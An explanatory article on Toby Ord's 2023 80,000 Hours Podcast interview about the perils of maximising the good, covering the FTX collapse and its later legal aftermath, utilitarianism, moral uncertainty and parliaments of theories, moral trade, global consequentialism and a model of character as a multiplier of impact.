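# Toby Ord on the perils of maximising the good (80,000 Hours Podcast #163, 2023)

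## What is the episode, and what prompted it?

Episode 163 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast is a three-hour interview by Rob Wiblin with Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford University, about why people who want to do good shouldn't try to do the most good possible. Wiblin was head of research at 80,000 Hours, the non-profit that produces the podcast and advises people on careers that help others. They recorded the interview in June 2023, and it came out on 8 September.

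Ord warns against maximising in this episode, though he did much to get people to measure how much good they do. He trained as a mathematician before turning to philosophy. His early work on global health and poverty led him to found Giving What We Can, an international society whose members had pledged more than $3 billion by the time of the episode to the most effective charities they could find. Wiblin introduces him as perhaps the prime mover in the emergence of effective altruism between 2007 and 2013. Effective altruism is both the idea of using evidence and reasoning to help others as effectively as possible and the movement based on that idea. Ord later wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

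The interview grew out of Ord's opening address in February 2023 at the San Francisco Bay Area edition of Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference. He had been asked to speak about the movement's past year, which had ended with the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was by then the most famous person in effective altruism. Wiblin saw the recording on YouTube and invited Ord back onto the show. Neither man tried to reconstruct the fraud. Ord said in June that he did not know what had motivated Bankman-Fried, and he offered lessons meant to apply whatever the motive was.

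After FTX and the early history of the movement, the conversation turns to utilitarianism and then to two arguments against relying entirely on one goal or one moral theory. The first is that pushing a single goal to its limit destroys other things of value, and the second is that people with different moral views can gain by trading with one another. Ord then explains global consequentialism, the subject of his doctoral thesis, which holds that we should judge rules, motives and character, as well as acts, by their outcomes. He also sketches a small mathematical model of how much personal integrity matters. A long discussion of AI companies and AI risk follows. The interview closes with infinite ethics, which some guests on the show had presented as an inescapable problem for any fully impartial theory, and with how Ord came to produce some of the best photographs of the whole Earth from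 space.

### The rise and fall of FTX

Bankman-Fried said he planned to make a great deal of money in order to give it away. During 2022 an associated grant-maker, the FTX Future Fund, tried to expand its giving very quickly. Ord could see why, because money that arrives slowly may do less good if humanity is passing through a critical period. In the February talk he estimated that the new donor had roughly doubled the funds committed to the movement's causes. Wiblin guessed that the amount people were trying to hand out each month had about tripled.

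Ord was uneasy about this well before anything went wrong. Every week or month he heard of a new prize larger than any he had known, sometimes for the best blog post on a given subject, and he remarks that he could probably have earned more by giving up philosophy for blogging. He also thought the money made people's motives harder to judge. Jobs in the movement had once paid well below market rates, so anyone who took one evidently cared about the work, but by 2022 he could no longer infer that about a newcomer. The political spending bothered him too. He and others had worked for years to keep effective altruism out of party politics, because they believed that people on any side could want to help, and a single large donor could now undo that work.

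Then FTX went bankrupt. The news puzzled Ord at first, because an exchange that only holds its customers' assets should not be able to lose them. As he understood it in June 2023, the cause was a secret relationship between FTX and Alameda, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried had also founded. FTX gave Alameda better access to the exchange than other traders had. Customers' deposits also appeared to be serving as security for Alameda's trades, so when the trades failed, the deposits were lost too. Ord expected customers to lose "a very large fraction" of their money. He said the collapse also harmed the charities and projects that had been promised funds, and members of the movement who had nothing to do with the company.

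Bankman-Fried's trial had not yet begun, and Ord joked that he should have put "allegedly" into every sentence. In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Ord had also left open whether anyone else knew, and the trial showed that others did. Prosecutors charged four other executives of FTX and Alameda, and members of Bankman-Fried's executive team testified against him.

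Bankman-Fried appealed his conviction and lost on 12 June 2026, when the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). The facts behind the ruling are worse than Ord's picture of deposits backing risky trades. Prosecutors had argued that Bankman-Fried promised customers their funds would be secure, then moved the money freely to Alameda and elsewhere, partly for his own benefit. The Second Circuit found that the testimony proved he was the driving force of the fraud. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). On 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the government's reply was due on 16 November. As of late October, the Supreme Court had set no date for deciding whether to hear it, according to EconoTimes'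 *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

Ord turned out to be wrong about the customers' losses, at least in dollars. FTX (2026), now run for the benefit of its creditors, announced a fifth payout of about $900 million for the end of July 2026. Unchained reported that this payout brings customers inside and outside the United States to 105% of their allowed claims, and holders of the smallest claims to 120%. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the crypto industry, notes that FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic became very valuable after the collapse and substantially helped to pay customers back.

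Those percentages make the recovery look better than it is, though, because the bankruptcy court values each claim at the prices of 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed, and pays in cash. If a customer's coin has tripled in price since then, a payment of 105% of the old price buys back only about a third of it. EconoTimes adds that the estate is still working through disputed claims, so the rates do not mean that every customer has been paid.

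Bankman-Fried's defence relied on the idea that the money was never really gone. On appeal he complained that the trial judge had stopped him from showing that his investments were sound and that people would eventually be repaid. The judges replied, in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), that the fraud was complete as soon as he transferred the customers' money, however strongly he believed he might return it. Ord had made the moral version of this point three years earlier. He said that if raiding the deposits had paid for one more trade and that trade had saved the company, it would still have been illegal and, in his view, immoral. The repayments therefore don't affect Ord's moral judgement, though they do correct his forecast.

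### Utilitarianism and the limits it lacks

Such a verdict, that an act is wrong even if it succeeds, fits poorly with utilitarianism, the moral theory Ord spent his student years on. Utilitarianism combines two claims. The first, called consequentialism, is that only the goodness of outcomes matters morally, so motives, for instance, count only through their effects. The second is that an outcome is as good as the total wellbeing in it. Ord usually speaks of happiness, by which he means any positive experience, with suffering subtracted.

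Most people's morality has two kinds of limit that this theory lacks. One is a constraint, a limit on what a person may do to others even to bring about a better outcome. Killing is the obvious example. Ord grants that people waver in extreme cases, such as killing one person to stop a terrorist from destroying a whole city, but ordinarily they think there are things one should never or almost never do.

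The other is a prerogative, a freedom to choose something other than the option with the best outcome. Ord's example is a couple deciding how many children to have. Hardly anyone thinks they must work out which number is best for the world and have that many. People also think that someone who has earned money may spend it as they like, whereas a utilitarian may reply that they must send it wherever it helps most. Wiblin says the usual version of the theory makes the single best course of action mandatory.

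Ord thinks utilitarianism's lack of prerogatives causes it more trouble than its lack of constraints. A careful utilitarian will nearly always advise against killing, lying or stealing, because these acts tend to do damage well beyond the immediate victim, for example to reputations and trust. Ord says that moral philosophers in this tradition almost never recommend such acts, though they consider them wrong because of their effects and not in themselves. This reasoning is harder to apply to a case like the successful version of the FTX gamble, where the depositors are repaid and never find out. There the utilitarian's whole objection has to rest on the risk taken and on subtler harms. Utilitarians often can't use effects to justify prerogatives. If someone's money would do more good elsewhere, the theory in its usual form doesn't permit them to keep it.

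Wiblin also raises the complaint that a utilitarian gives justice and fairness no value of their own. Ord answers that utilitarians have often strongly defended both for the happiness they produce. He mentions John Stuart Mill, who argued for political liberty and women's legal rights, and Jeremy Bentham, who in the eighteenth century wanted better treatment for prisoners, legal protection for animals and homosexuality decriminalised. A theory that departs a long way from current opinion is less likely to carry the prejudices of its time, and Ord calls this its "reformative power". That departure also makes the theory dangerous, because it may be mistaken where it clashes with common intuition. Ord does not accept utilitarianism, but he wanted to take something from it.

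### Positive ethics

Ord took from utilitarianism an interest in the good that people could do but don't. Everyday morality consists largely of prohibitions, such as those against killing, stealing, cheating and lying. Utilitarians weigh benefits on the same scale as harms, so they consider failing to save ten lives extremely serious, perhaps as bad as killing ten people. Ord did not want to go that far. He argued that people can give to charity without breaking any of the everyday prohibitions, and that if their donations over a career save one life, or ten, or a hundred, people of almost any moral outlook should agree that this is a very big deal.

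By 2010 he was calling this approach "positive ethics", and it became one of the main ingredients of what he and others had begun to call effective altruism by 2012. It needs two principles, that helping others matters greatly and that helping ten people matters ten times as much as helping one. A person can hold both and still believe in constraints and prerogatives, or think that equality matters for its own sake. This is why Ord compares effective altruism to environmentalism or feminism, movements that point to something neglected without claiming to be the whole of ethics. The second principle is more demanding, and its proportionality is why the numbers matter so much. Many people would agree that saving ten is better than saving one without having thought about whether it is exactly ten times better.

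Ord came to the numbers through an essay for his master's degree at Oxford, which asked whether we ought to forgo a luxury whenever doing so would enable someone's life to be saved. At first he thought we obviously should. Then he saw that the same reasoning would apply to the next luxury, and the one after that. The question led him back to Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which compares refusing to give aid with walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. He was struck that Singer gave away a substantial part of his income.

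On this view, how much a person owes depends on what a gift can achieve, and Ord distrusted claims in advertisements that 20 cents could save a child. His wife, then a medical student, told him that 20 cents is roughly the price of the liquid in the syringe. Someone must also pay for the syringe and for the health worker who travels to the village. Most of the children who get the vaccine would never have caught the disease, or would have survived it, so a programme has to vaccinate many children for each death it prevents.

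Ord got better figures from Jason Matheny, who had helped write the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a survey of what different health programmes achieve for their cost. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, in effect years of healthy life, which makes it possible to compare a treatment that prevents deaths with one that cures blindness. Across the 108 interventions in Ord's data, the median cost was about $300 per year of healthy life. He reckoned that many people in rich countries would pay up to $30,000 for an extra healthy year of their own, so the median programme was about 100 times better value than that. Some programmes were ten times better value than the median, and a few were ten times better than those. The best was about 10,000 times better value than the worst.

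A $1,000 gift buys about 12 days of healthy life at $30,000 per healthy year, a little over three years at the median price, and more than 300 years at the far end, where a healthy year would cost about $3.

Ord accepts that errors in the methods explain part of this spread and that the extremes may be exaggerated. The worst errors are likely to be at the extremes, since an intervention can reach the top of such a list partly because someone overestimated it. He still believes the spread is real because eradicating smallpox was more cost-effective than any of the 108 interventions. Smallpox eradication shows that results on this scale are possible, but it gives less support to any particular figure on the list, because people picked it out afterwards as a success.

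Even if the true spread were a tenth as wide, it would change how a donor ought to think. If charities differed by a factor of two, the decision to give would matter more than the choice of charity. With a factor of 100 between the median and the best, someone who gives to a respectable median programme achieves 1% of what the same money could have done, and by the second principle the missing 99% is people left without help. Settling for good enough starts to look like a serious moral failure, and Ord's list, where each step up multiplies the good done by ten, gives a donor no stopping point. It is easy to apply the same reasoning to making money, and Ord suspects that Bankman-Fried found some encouragement in a community ready to think that ten times as much money might be ten times as helpful.

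## Why aim for most of the good and not the most?

Ord's health figures give a donor reason to keep moving up the list, so he needs to explain where to stop. He starts with a choice between saving one life, saving 99 and saving 100. On the usual version of utilitarianism, saving 100 is right and saving either 99 or one is wrong. Ord thinks this puts the line in the wrong place, because moving from one to 99 saves 98 more lives, while moving from 99 to 100 saves one more. He told 80,000 Hours that if he had to reduce the case to one piece of advice, it would be "don't save only one".

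This advice rests on scalar consequentialism, which ranks acts from better to worse by their outcomes instead of counting only the best one as right. Ord finds this view in Bentham and in Mill, who wrote that acts are right in proportion to the good they do, and he says modern consequentialists are moving back towards it.

But the example gives no reason to stop at 99. The hundredth life is worth as much as the one life in the first option, and a scalar consequentialist still ranks saving 100 above saving 99, even though they don't call the person who saves 99 a wrongdoer. An April Fools' post on the movement's online forum made fun of the idea of stopping short by putting five drowning children in Singer's pond and advising the passer-by to pull out three or four, because maximising is dangerous. Ord said in the February talk that reaching the maximum is even better if you can. For his warning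 to apply, the last step has to involve some harm or loss that the count of lives leaves out.

### What the last few per cent cost

In the over-optimisation argument, someone judges their options by a single measure and ranks them from the largest gain to the smallest. The first few options bring large gains and often help with the rest of life too. Towards the end of the list, the gains are tiny and some options wreck everything else the person values. The person will take those options anyway, because they look only at that measure and it still improves slightly.

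In the talk, Ord drew this as two curves on a graph, with the pressure to optimise for happiness increasing from left to right. One curve shows how good the outcomes are judged by happiness alone. It rises steeply, then flattens as the good opportunities run out. The other shows how good the same outcomes are if other things matter as well as happiness. It also rises at first, but drops near the right-hand edge.

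Ord gives the example of someone who takes up running. At first their times, health and mood all improve. If they come to care only about speed, they may well reach the fastest time they could ever run, but sacrifice their relationships and career to do it. Similarly, government targets for hospital waiting times work well until staff start giving worse care to get people through the waiting room.

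The sorting doesn't guarantee that the last options will be destructive, since an option can add little to one measure without harming any other. Wiblin gives a better reason to expect harm, which is that people have usually already done the things that make them happier without much sacrifice. The remaining options are the ones they were most reluctant to take, such as quitting work to take heroin all the time. Time and money are also limited, so the last hours a person can give to a cause have to come from sleep or time with friends. The argument therefore applies better to a whole life than to a single donation. A donor who can give the same amount to a charity that saves 99 people or to one that saves 100 gives up nothing by choosing the second.

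Ord took the phrase "maximization is perilous" from Holden Karnofsky, a funder of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Karnofsky published *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* on 2 September 2022, ten weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy. He added that effective altruists are trying to maximise something they disagree about and can't define or measure. Some think that the more people there are in the distant future, the better, and others think nearly the opposite. If both groups pursued their goals without limit, they would have to treat each other as enemies.

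Karnofsky believed in September that the movement mostly avoided these dangers because its members were moderate people with mixed values. After FTX collapsed, he wrote that he would make that part of the essay less reassuring. A reader using the name Ardenlk had replied that most of the pressure on people is to be moderate anyway, since they want to be liked and to live normal lives. David Manheim thought the damage was already visible. In *Doing good best isn't the EA ideal* (2022), he argued that the maximising attitude pushes people towards a few narrow careers that suit very few of them, and that a group rarely does best when each member tries to maximise their own impact.

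### When someone is unsure what matters

Ord thinks nobody should be certain which moral theory is correct, and some invented numbers show how little doubt his argument needs. Suppose someone already puts 90% of their possible effort into making people happy. Going to 100% would add 1 unit of happiness and destroy freedom worth 141 units. If only happiness matters, the last push is worth 1. If freedom matters too, it is worth −140. Let *p* be the person's credence in the second theory, meaning the probability they give to its being correct. The expected value of the last push is then

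(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 140 = 1 − 141*p*

This is positive only when *p* is below 1/141, or about 0.7%. Someone who is 99% sure that only happiness matters should still stop at 90%. If the loss were 10 units instead of 140, stopping would be justified only if *p* were above 1/11, or about 9%.

The calculation assumes that a unit of value means the same thing in both theories. Newberry and Ord (2021) acknowledge in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that philosophers have no widely accepted way to make such comparisons. For instance, it is unclear how wrong eating pork is on a theory that forbids it absolutely, compared with a utilitarian theory that weighs the diner's pleasure against the pig's suffering. If the right exchange rate turned the loss of 140 units into a loss of half a unit, the person would need a credence above two-thirds for stopping to make sense.

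Choosing the option with the highest sum is still maximising, with a weighted blend of theories in place of happiness. Philosophers call this method maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how good a choice an option is according to a given theory. So the example shows that it is a mistake to maximise by one theory while doubting that theory, but not that maximising in general is a mistake. If the blend omits something important, the over-optimisation problem comes back.

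The same method can even recommend maximising. Suppose the person who is 99% sure about happiness moves a tenth of a percentage point of that credence to a third theory, on which the last push is worth a million units, perhaps because it counts faint effects on an enormous number of future people. That adds about 1,000 to the expected value of the last push, which far outweighs the difference of about 0.4 that favoured stopping. Newberry and Ord call this problem fanaticism. They imagine a theory on which killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being, and point out that it could dominate the decisions of someone who hardly believes it.

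### A parliament of theories

One way to avoid both the exchange rate and the fanaticism is for the person to imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to their credence in it, about one for each percentage point. The delegates negotiate, trade votes, suggest compromises and then vote. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who worked on the idea with Ord, publicly described it as a metaphor and did not think it was literally correct (Bostrom, 2009). In Newberry and Ord's version, the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. This belief gives even a large majority some reason to bargain with a small minority.

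Newberry and Ord apply this to Kira's choice between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only humans, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a flat ban on pork. If she followed her favourite theory, she would choose the pork pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, which many delegates would not pick first but none would strongly oppose.

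In the parliament, Kira never has to convert one theory's units into another's, and a theory gets no extra seats for having enormous stakes. But the parliament protects small minorities less well than the sum did. With 1% credence, the theory that values freedom has one delegate in a hundred. If the only question is whether to make the last push, the other 99 have no reason to make a deal, because they would be giving up a full unit of happiness to remove a 1% risk of losing that unit. The lone delegate needs other decisions to trade on.

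*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a case where such a trade works. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping local homeless people. She is split evenly between a utilitarian theory, on which the money is by far the bigger issue, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing is. Under the bargaining approach, if she takes the decisions separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, so that she follows each theory on the issue that matters more under that theory.

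Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the imagined debate with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. For each option, they take how far each theory rates it above a fallback, raise that to the power of the person's credence in the theory, and multiply the results. The person picks the option with the largest product. Suppose one option scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores the reverse, a compromise scores 0.7 on both, and the fallback scores 0 on both. The person then picks the compromise for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7.

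Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer here, provided the two scales match. If someone multiplies all the first theory's scores by ten, a person who splits their credence evenly and maximises expected choiceworthiness will switch to the option with the highest score under that theory, but the bargaining answer won't change.

Bargaining has its own problems. It still involves maximising something, now a product. No fact settles what the fallback should be, because moral theories can't actually leave a negotiation. The parliament's preferences can also form a cycle. With three equally credible theories, two-thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Settling every decision of a lifetime in one session would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior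 to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

Someone with substantial credence in each of two theories can often reach the same compromise by either method. But the methods give different results when the doubt is small, so whether a 1% doubt justifies stopping depends heavily on how the person handles uncertainty.

### Trading with people who disagree

None of this persuades someone who is certain that only happiness matters. Ord replies that such a person shares a movement, and a world, with people who value other things, and that pursuing one's own goal to the maximum is uncooperative. He connects this with what he calls moral trade, which is trade made possible by differences in people's moral views.

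*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals and gives about $100 a year to fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. They agree that he will become a vegetarian if she gives 1% of her income to the poor. Paul makes a small sacrifice and gets several hundred dollars a year for his cause. Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals, since there are now two vegetarians instead of one.

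Trade can work even between opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like. The deal can make sense even with some disagreement about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each values the original pair of gifts as much as a single $500 gift to their own side. They should still trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

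These deals support restraint only where the other party gives something in return. Victoria is still doing as much as she can for animals, and has found a better way to do it. If Christopher kept his $1,000 at home while Rebecca gave hers, he would only be helping the other side. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay made this objection in general terms, arguing that people should trade while they have common ground, but that beyond that point whoever maximises will shape the world more.

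One fair objection to restraint is that nobody reciprocates it. The objection is weaker when restraint earns trust, because a person who will do anything for one goal makes a poor partner. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, a consequentialist should break a deal once they have got what they wanted, if nobody can enforce it and breaking it wouldn't harm their reputation. Someone with a rigid rule against lying and breaking promises is easier to trade with.

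Even honest people find moral trade difficult. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, though they could check up on each other or each put down a deposit they would lose by cheating. She would find it harder to know whether Paul would have become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul may not know either. Contracts don't solve this second problem, which gets worse the longer the deal lasts. Wiblin adds that paying people not to do something gives others a reason to claim they were about to do it.

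This may be why the successful examples are small or short. In *Ethics trading*, Kaufman (2015) describes sometimes passing up meat so that a vegan friend can have some cheese. During the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites matched voters in different states who wanted to swap votes, and a federal appeals court later held that such swaps were legal. Before the 2012 election, a site called Repledge offered to cancel out Republican and Democratic donations and send the money to charity, but it closed before anyone could trade. Pelc (2025) studied people's willingness to make such deals and concludes that moral trade "holds promise" but that the design of the exchange matters.

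### How much is "most"?

In his notes on effective altruism, Michael Nielsen observes that people often sum it up as doing the most good possible, though many in the movement already back away from that. Wiblin suggested replacing it with "do most of the good that you can". Anyone who does more than half the good they could would meet this standard, and they would have far more room for the rest of their life.

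Ord liked the slogan and joked that the marketing needed work. But it is hard to reconcile with his talk, where he said that doubling the benefit matters as much as everything achieved so far. Under Wiblin's standard, a person who could save 100 people may stop at 51, but under Ord's, the other 49 matter nearly as much as the 51 already saved, and the person should want a very good reason for not saving them. Ord's own phrase, "strive for excellence rather than perfection", fits his example better, because a person following it could be excused for failing to save the hundredth person but not the fifty-second.

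Both phrases also require knowing roughly how much good is possible. Ord thinks people sometimes find a way to do ten times better than anyone before them. If that happens, someone who thought they were achieving 90% of the maximum was really achieving 9%. On his health figures, the median programme achieves far less than half as much as the best ones, so even Wiblin's relaxed slogan would rule out giving to it.

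A committed maximiser can accept all of this and reply that it only describes bad maximising. If burning out or losing friends' trust reduces the good a person does, a correct calculation already includes those effects. The same reply applies to Manheim's argument, since the best plan for a group would include a variety of careers. Karnofsky, who anticipated this reply, agrees that being trustworthy and keeping options open would serve almost any goal, but he doubts that anyone can make the case convincingly enough for a whole community to act on it. He thinks that if 80% of the movement's utilitarians decided that honesty serves their goals and 20% decided that it doesn't, the community would be unusually dishonest, and the 20% might change the calculation for everyone else.

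Ord has two further answers. The first is that honesty is partly good in itself, which a strict utilitarian will deny. The second, which a strict utilitarian can accept, is that spreading a goal can make it harder to achieve. A perfect maximiser might avoid every pitfall, but a movement that urges thousands of imperfect people to maximise produces deceit and division. This is a good reason to change what the movement tells people, though it doesn't show that maximising the good was the wrong standard.

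In the comments under Karnofsky's essay, NunoSempere argued that better calculations could fix some of these problems, and that people should switch to them once they are good enough. Guy Raveh asked how anyone would know when that was. NunoSempere pointed out that people already defer to published career rankings and have more reason to do so as the research behind them improves. That justifies trusting a calculation more over time, but it doesn't identify when to trust it completely.

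## How should someone who cares about outcomes decide, and how much does character matter?

Ord thinks a sensible utilitarian will often decide without calculating. Utilitarianism provides a criterion of rightness, a standard for judging whether an act was right, but it leaves open which decision procedure a person should use to choose what to do. A naive utilitarian uses the criterion as the decision procedure, calculating the consequences of each option and choosing the one with the best total. Ord says utilitarian philosophers have called this a mistake for more than 200 years, although most people who teach ethics at universities imply that it is part of the theory.

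Thinking about a standard all the time is often a poor way of meeting it. Ord gives the example of someone who wants to be as happy as possible. They work out which breakfast cereal would make them happiest, then wonder whether chewing it more slowly would help. They will probably end up less happy than someone who just eats breakfast. Philosophers call this the paradox of hedonism, though Ord says it isn't really a paradox.

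Bias makes the calculation less accurate when other people's happiness is also at stake. Someone might decide that they would get more happiness from a friend's possession than the friend does, and steal it. Random errors in such estimates would tend to cancel out over many decisions, but errors in the person's own favour add up, and a clever person can find better arguments for them.

A utilitarian should use whichever method of deciding leads to the most happiness, even if that means deciding as a follower of Immanuel Kant would. In *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, Ord (2005) raised the possibility that a consequentialist should give up calculating altogether. That seems too strong, since his own health figures came from calculation and improve on what most donors would guess. A donor comparing charities can use published data that others have checked, and usually gains nothing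 personally if one charity comes out ahead. Someone wondering whether to deceive a business partner has no such data and nobody to check their calculation, and they stand to gain from the deception.

### Judging rules and character by their outcomes

Ord's 2009 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Beyond action*, develops this reply into a full theory. Act consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, and rules by whether they lead to the right acts. Rule consequentialists start by judging rules by their outcomes, then judge acts by whether they follow the best rules. Ord argues that neither approach can properly assess how people make decisions or what motivates them. Global consequentialists judge everything directly by its outcomes, including acts, rules, motives, character and institutions. Suppose a society does best with a strict rule against lying, but one particular lie would save a life. An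 act consequentialist calls the lie right, and a strict rule consequentialist calls it wrong. A global consequentialist says both that the strict rule is the best rule and that the lie is the best act.

Some well-known papers on the view extend it to sewer systems and climates. Ord accepts this, but he compares things only with others of the same kind. He gives most attention to decision procedures, which govern a person's conscious choices, and to character, which governs much of what they do without thinking. A trait counts as a virtue if it systematically leads to better outcomes, an approach that the philosopher Julia Driver pioneered. Traits can have effects even when nobody acts on them deliberately. SebastianSchmidt's summary of the thesis (*SebastianSchmidt's Quick takes*, 2023) mentions how much a person blushes and what their face shows when they hear something.

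Ord hoped the theory would bring consequentialists closer to deontology, which treats ethics as a system of rules, and to virtue ethics, which treats it as a matter of being a good person. A global consequentialist can endorse many of the same rules and virtues because they produce good outcomes. Derek Parfit, who supervised the thesis, compared Kantians and consequentialists to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

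Ord admits that philosophers in the other traditions have not accepted the offer, and jokes that few of them have read his thesis. They think something other than good outcomes makes a rule or a trait right. Kant's test is whether a person could rationally will that everyone act on the same principle. If everyone lied whenever they could get away with it, nobody would believe anyone, and lying would stop working. Ord thinks the test gets other cases wrong. It seems to forbid always trying to be the first to offer help and the last to complain, because not everyone can be first or last. This is a problem for Kant's test, but it doesn't show that outcomes make a rule right.

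A virtue ethicist can object similarly. If vanity reliably made surgeons practise harder and so saved lives, their vanity would be fortunate, but it still might not be a virtue. Ord concedes that a critic could reasonably say he had found the right virtues for the wrong reason. The reason also matters in practice, because someone who values honesty only for its effects has grounds to drop it whenever they believe those effects have changed.

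Consequentialists have their own difficulty with the theory. In *Doing the Best We Can't*, Gitlesen (2016) says the main objection is that the best motives could make the best act impossible. Imagine a mother whose love for her child does more good over her lifetime than any other motive could. One day she can save either her child or two strangers, and she loves her child too much to save the strangers. A global consequentialist seems to say that she ought to have that love and ought to save the strangers, although she can't do both. The philosopher Bart Streumer argued in *Utilitas* in 2003 that consequentialism applies not to everything but only to things that are part of a combination the person could bring about.

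Gitlesen defends the theory with the principle that nobody ought to do what they can't. If the mother can't combine the best motive with the best act, she has no duty to do so. Parfit objected that if motives determine every act, a person can only ever do one thing, so this defence absurdly implies that nobody ever acts wrongly. Gitlesen answers that we should judge people only by what is right given what they know, though he doesn't find this answer entirely satisfying. He accepts that psychopaths never do anything wrong if they really can't respond to moral considerations. A global consequentialist who dislikes that conclusion can instead say that the mother has the right motive and does the wrong act. This is consistent, but it doesn't help her choose.

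### Follow common sense and depart from it rarely

In the February talk, Ord's best guess at a good decision procedure was to stay close to common-sense morality. It contains the accumulated wisdom of thousands of years, while a clever new idea might not last a year, and its rules can be right even when the reasons people give for them are wrong. Ord still wanted people to look for places where common sense is mistaken, because finding one is extremely valuable. But since most new moral ideas are wrong, he advised discussing them with friends and colleagues and listening to critics. He said he departed from common sense himself by treating cost-effective giving as central to living morally and by counting existential risk among the main problems people face today.

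Exceptions are risky even for people with good judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking a promise would do more good than keeping it in one case out of 100, and that a person has a 90% chance of judging each case correctly. Over 1,000 cases, they will spot nine of the ten real exceptions and wrongly see an exception in 99 of the other 990. When they conclude that a case is an exception, they are right about one time in 12. They would do better to keep every promise, unless a justified breach does at least 11 times as much good as an unjustified one does harm.

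This advice leaves room for reformers like Bentham, who was ahead of common sense on animals and homosexuality. Neither his proposals nor Ord's two departures permitted anyone to deceive or rob people. Their supporters could also argue for them openly and give others a chance to find mistakes, which nobody can do with a secret exemption for themselves.

### Character as a multiplier

Ord doubts that anyone could have 100 times as much virtue as a typical person. A movement used to looking for hundredfold differences between charities could easily decide that character is a minor matter. His answer is a simple model:

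actual impact = raw impact × character

In the talk, Ord imagined character as a number between about −5 and +5, with 1 as the typical value. In the podcast, he put most people between −1 and +1, with perhaps a 3 for someone really virtuous. Wiblin suggested 0.3 or 0.4 as typical.

On a project with a raw impact of 10, a person with a character multiplier of 0.35 achieves 3.5, while a person with a multiplier of −0.2 achieves −2. With a raw impact of 1,000, they achieve 350 and −200. The same difference in character changes the outcome by 5.5 units on the small project and 550 on the large one.

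These numbers are illustrative, and Ord assumes that character multiplies impact but hasn't measured it. If character added or subtracted a fixed amount instead, it would matter as much on a small project as on a large one. Multiplying makes more sense for a founder who controls a whole company than for an employee whose colleagues check their work. The two ranges also differ on ordinary people, who achieve all of their raw impact in the talk's version and about a third of it in Wiblin's. Ord's argument works with either range, as long as the multiplier can fall below zero.

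Ord thinks bad character is most dangerous when someone plans to gain money or power first and do good with it later, because money can serve any purpose. A founder with a bad character could do about 1,000 times as much damage with a billion-dollar company as with a million-dollar one. Charities can do harm too, but effective altruists spend so much time evaluating them that they can usually avoid the harmful ones, and they have put far less effort into evaluating character.

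Ord thought people in effective altruism were already good at generosity and compassion. He wanted more integrity, which means living up to one's values in private as well as in public. Honesty lets others trust a person's words, and integrity lets them trust the person's actions, even when the person could defraud them. He also wanted more earnestness, which people don't usually count as a virtue. An earnest person makes their motives obvious, so others have less reason to suspect hidden ones. He suggested that people might avoid poker and other bluffing games so as not to train themselves to deceive, though he granted that a bluff might occasionally get a big company to change how it treats farm animals.

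According to Ord, earnest enthusiasm is hard to fake. But it is only evidence of what someone wants, and someone who sincerely wants to help the world can still cheat to do it. Integrity would rule out the cheating, but it is much harder to observe.

### Was Bankman-Fried a naive utilitarian?

Ord said in February that it increasingly seemed so. Bankman-Fried had grown up thinking about utilitarianism with his parents and was committed to it before he heard of effective altruism. Ord believed Bankman-Fried knew about the warnings against naive calculation and had dismissed them as soft. He told 80,000 Hours that Bankman-Fried might have seen them as good public relations, something to tell people before going back to the calculations.

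The October 2023 testimony of Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, fits this guess closely. She told the court that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules against lying and stealing within utilitarianism didn't work. In her account, he thought the only moral rule that mattered was to do whatever would maximise utility. She said this attitude had made her more willing to lie and steal over time. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had some reason to emphasise his influence on her, but her account is far more specific than the evidence Ord had.

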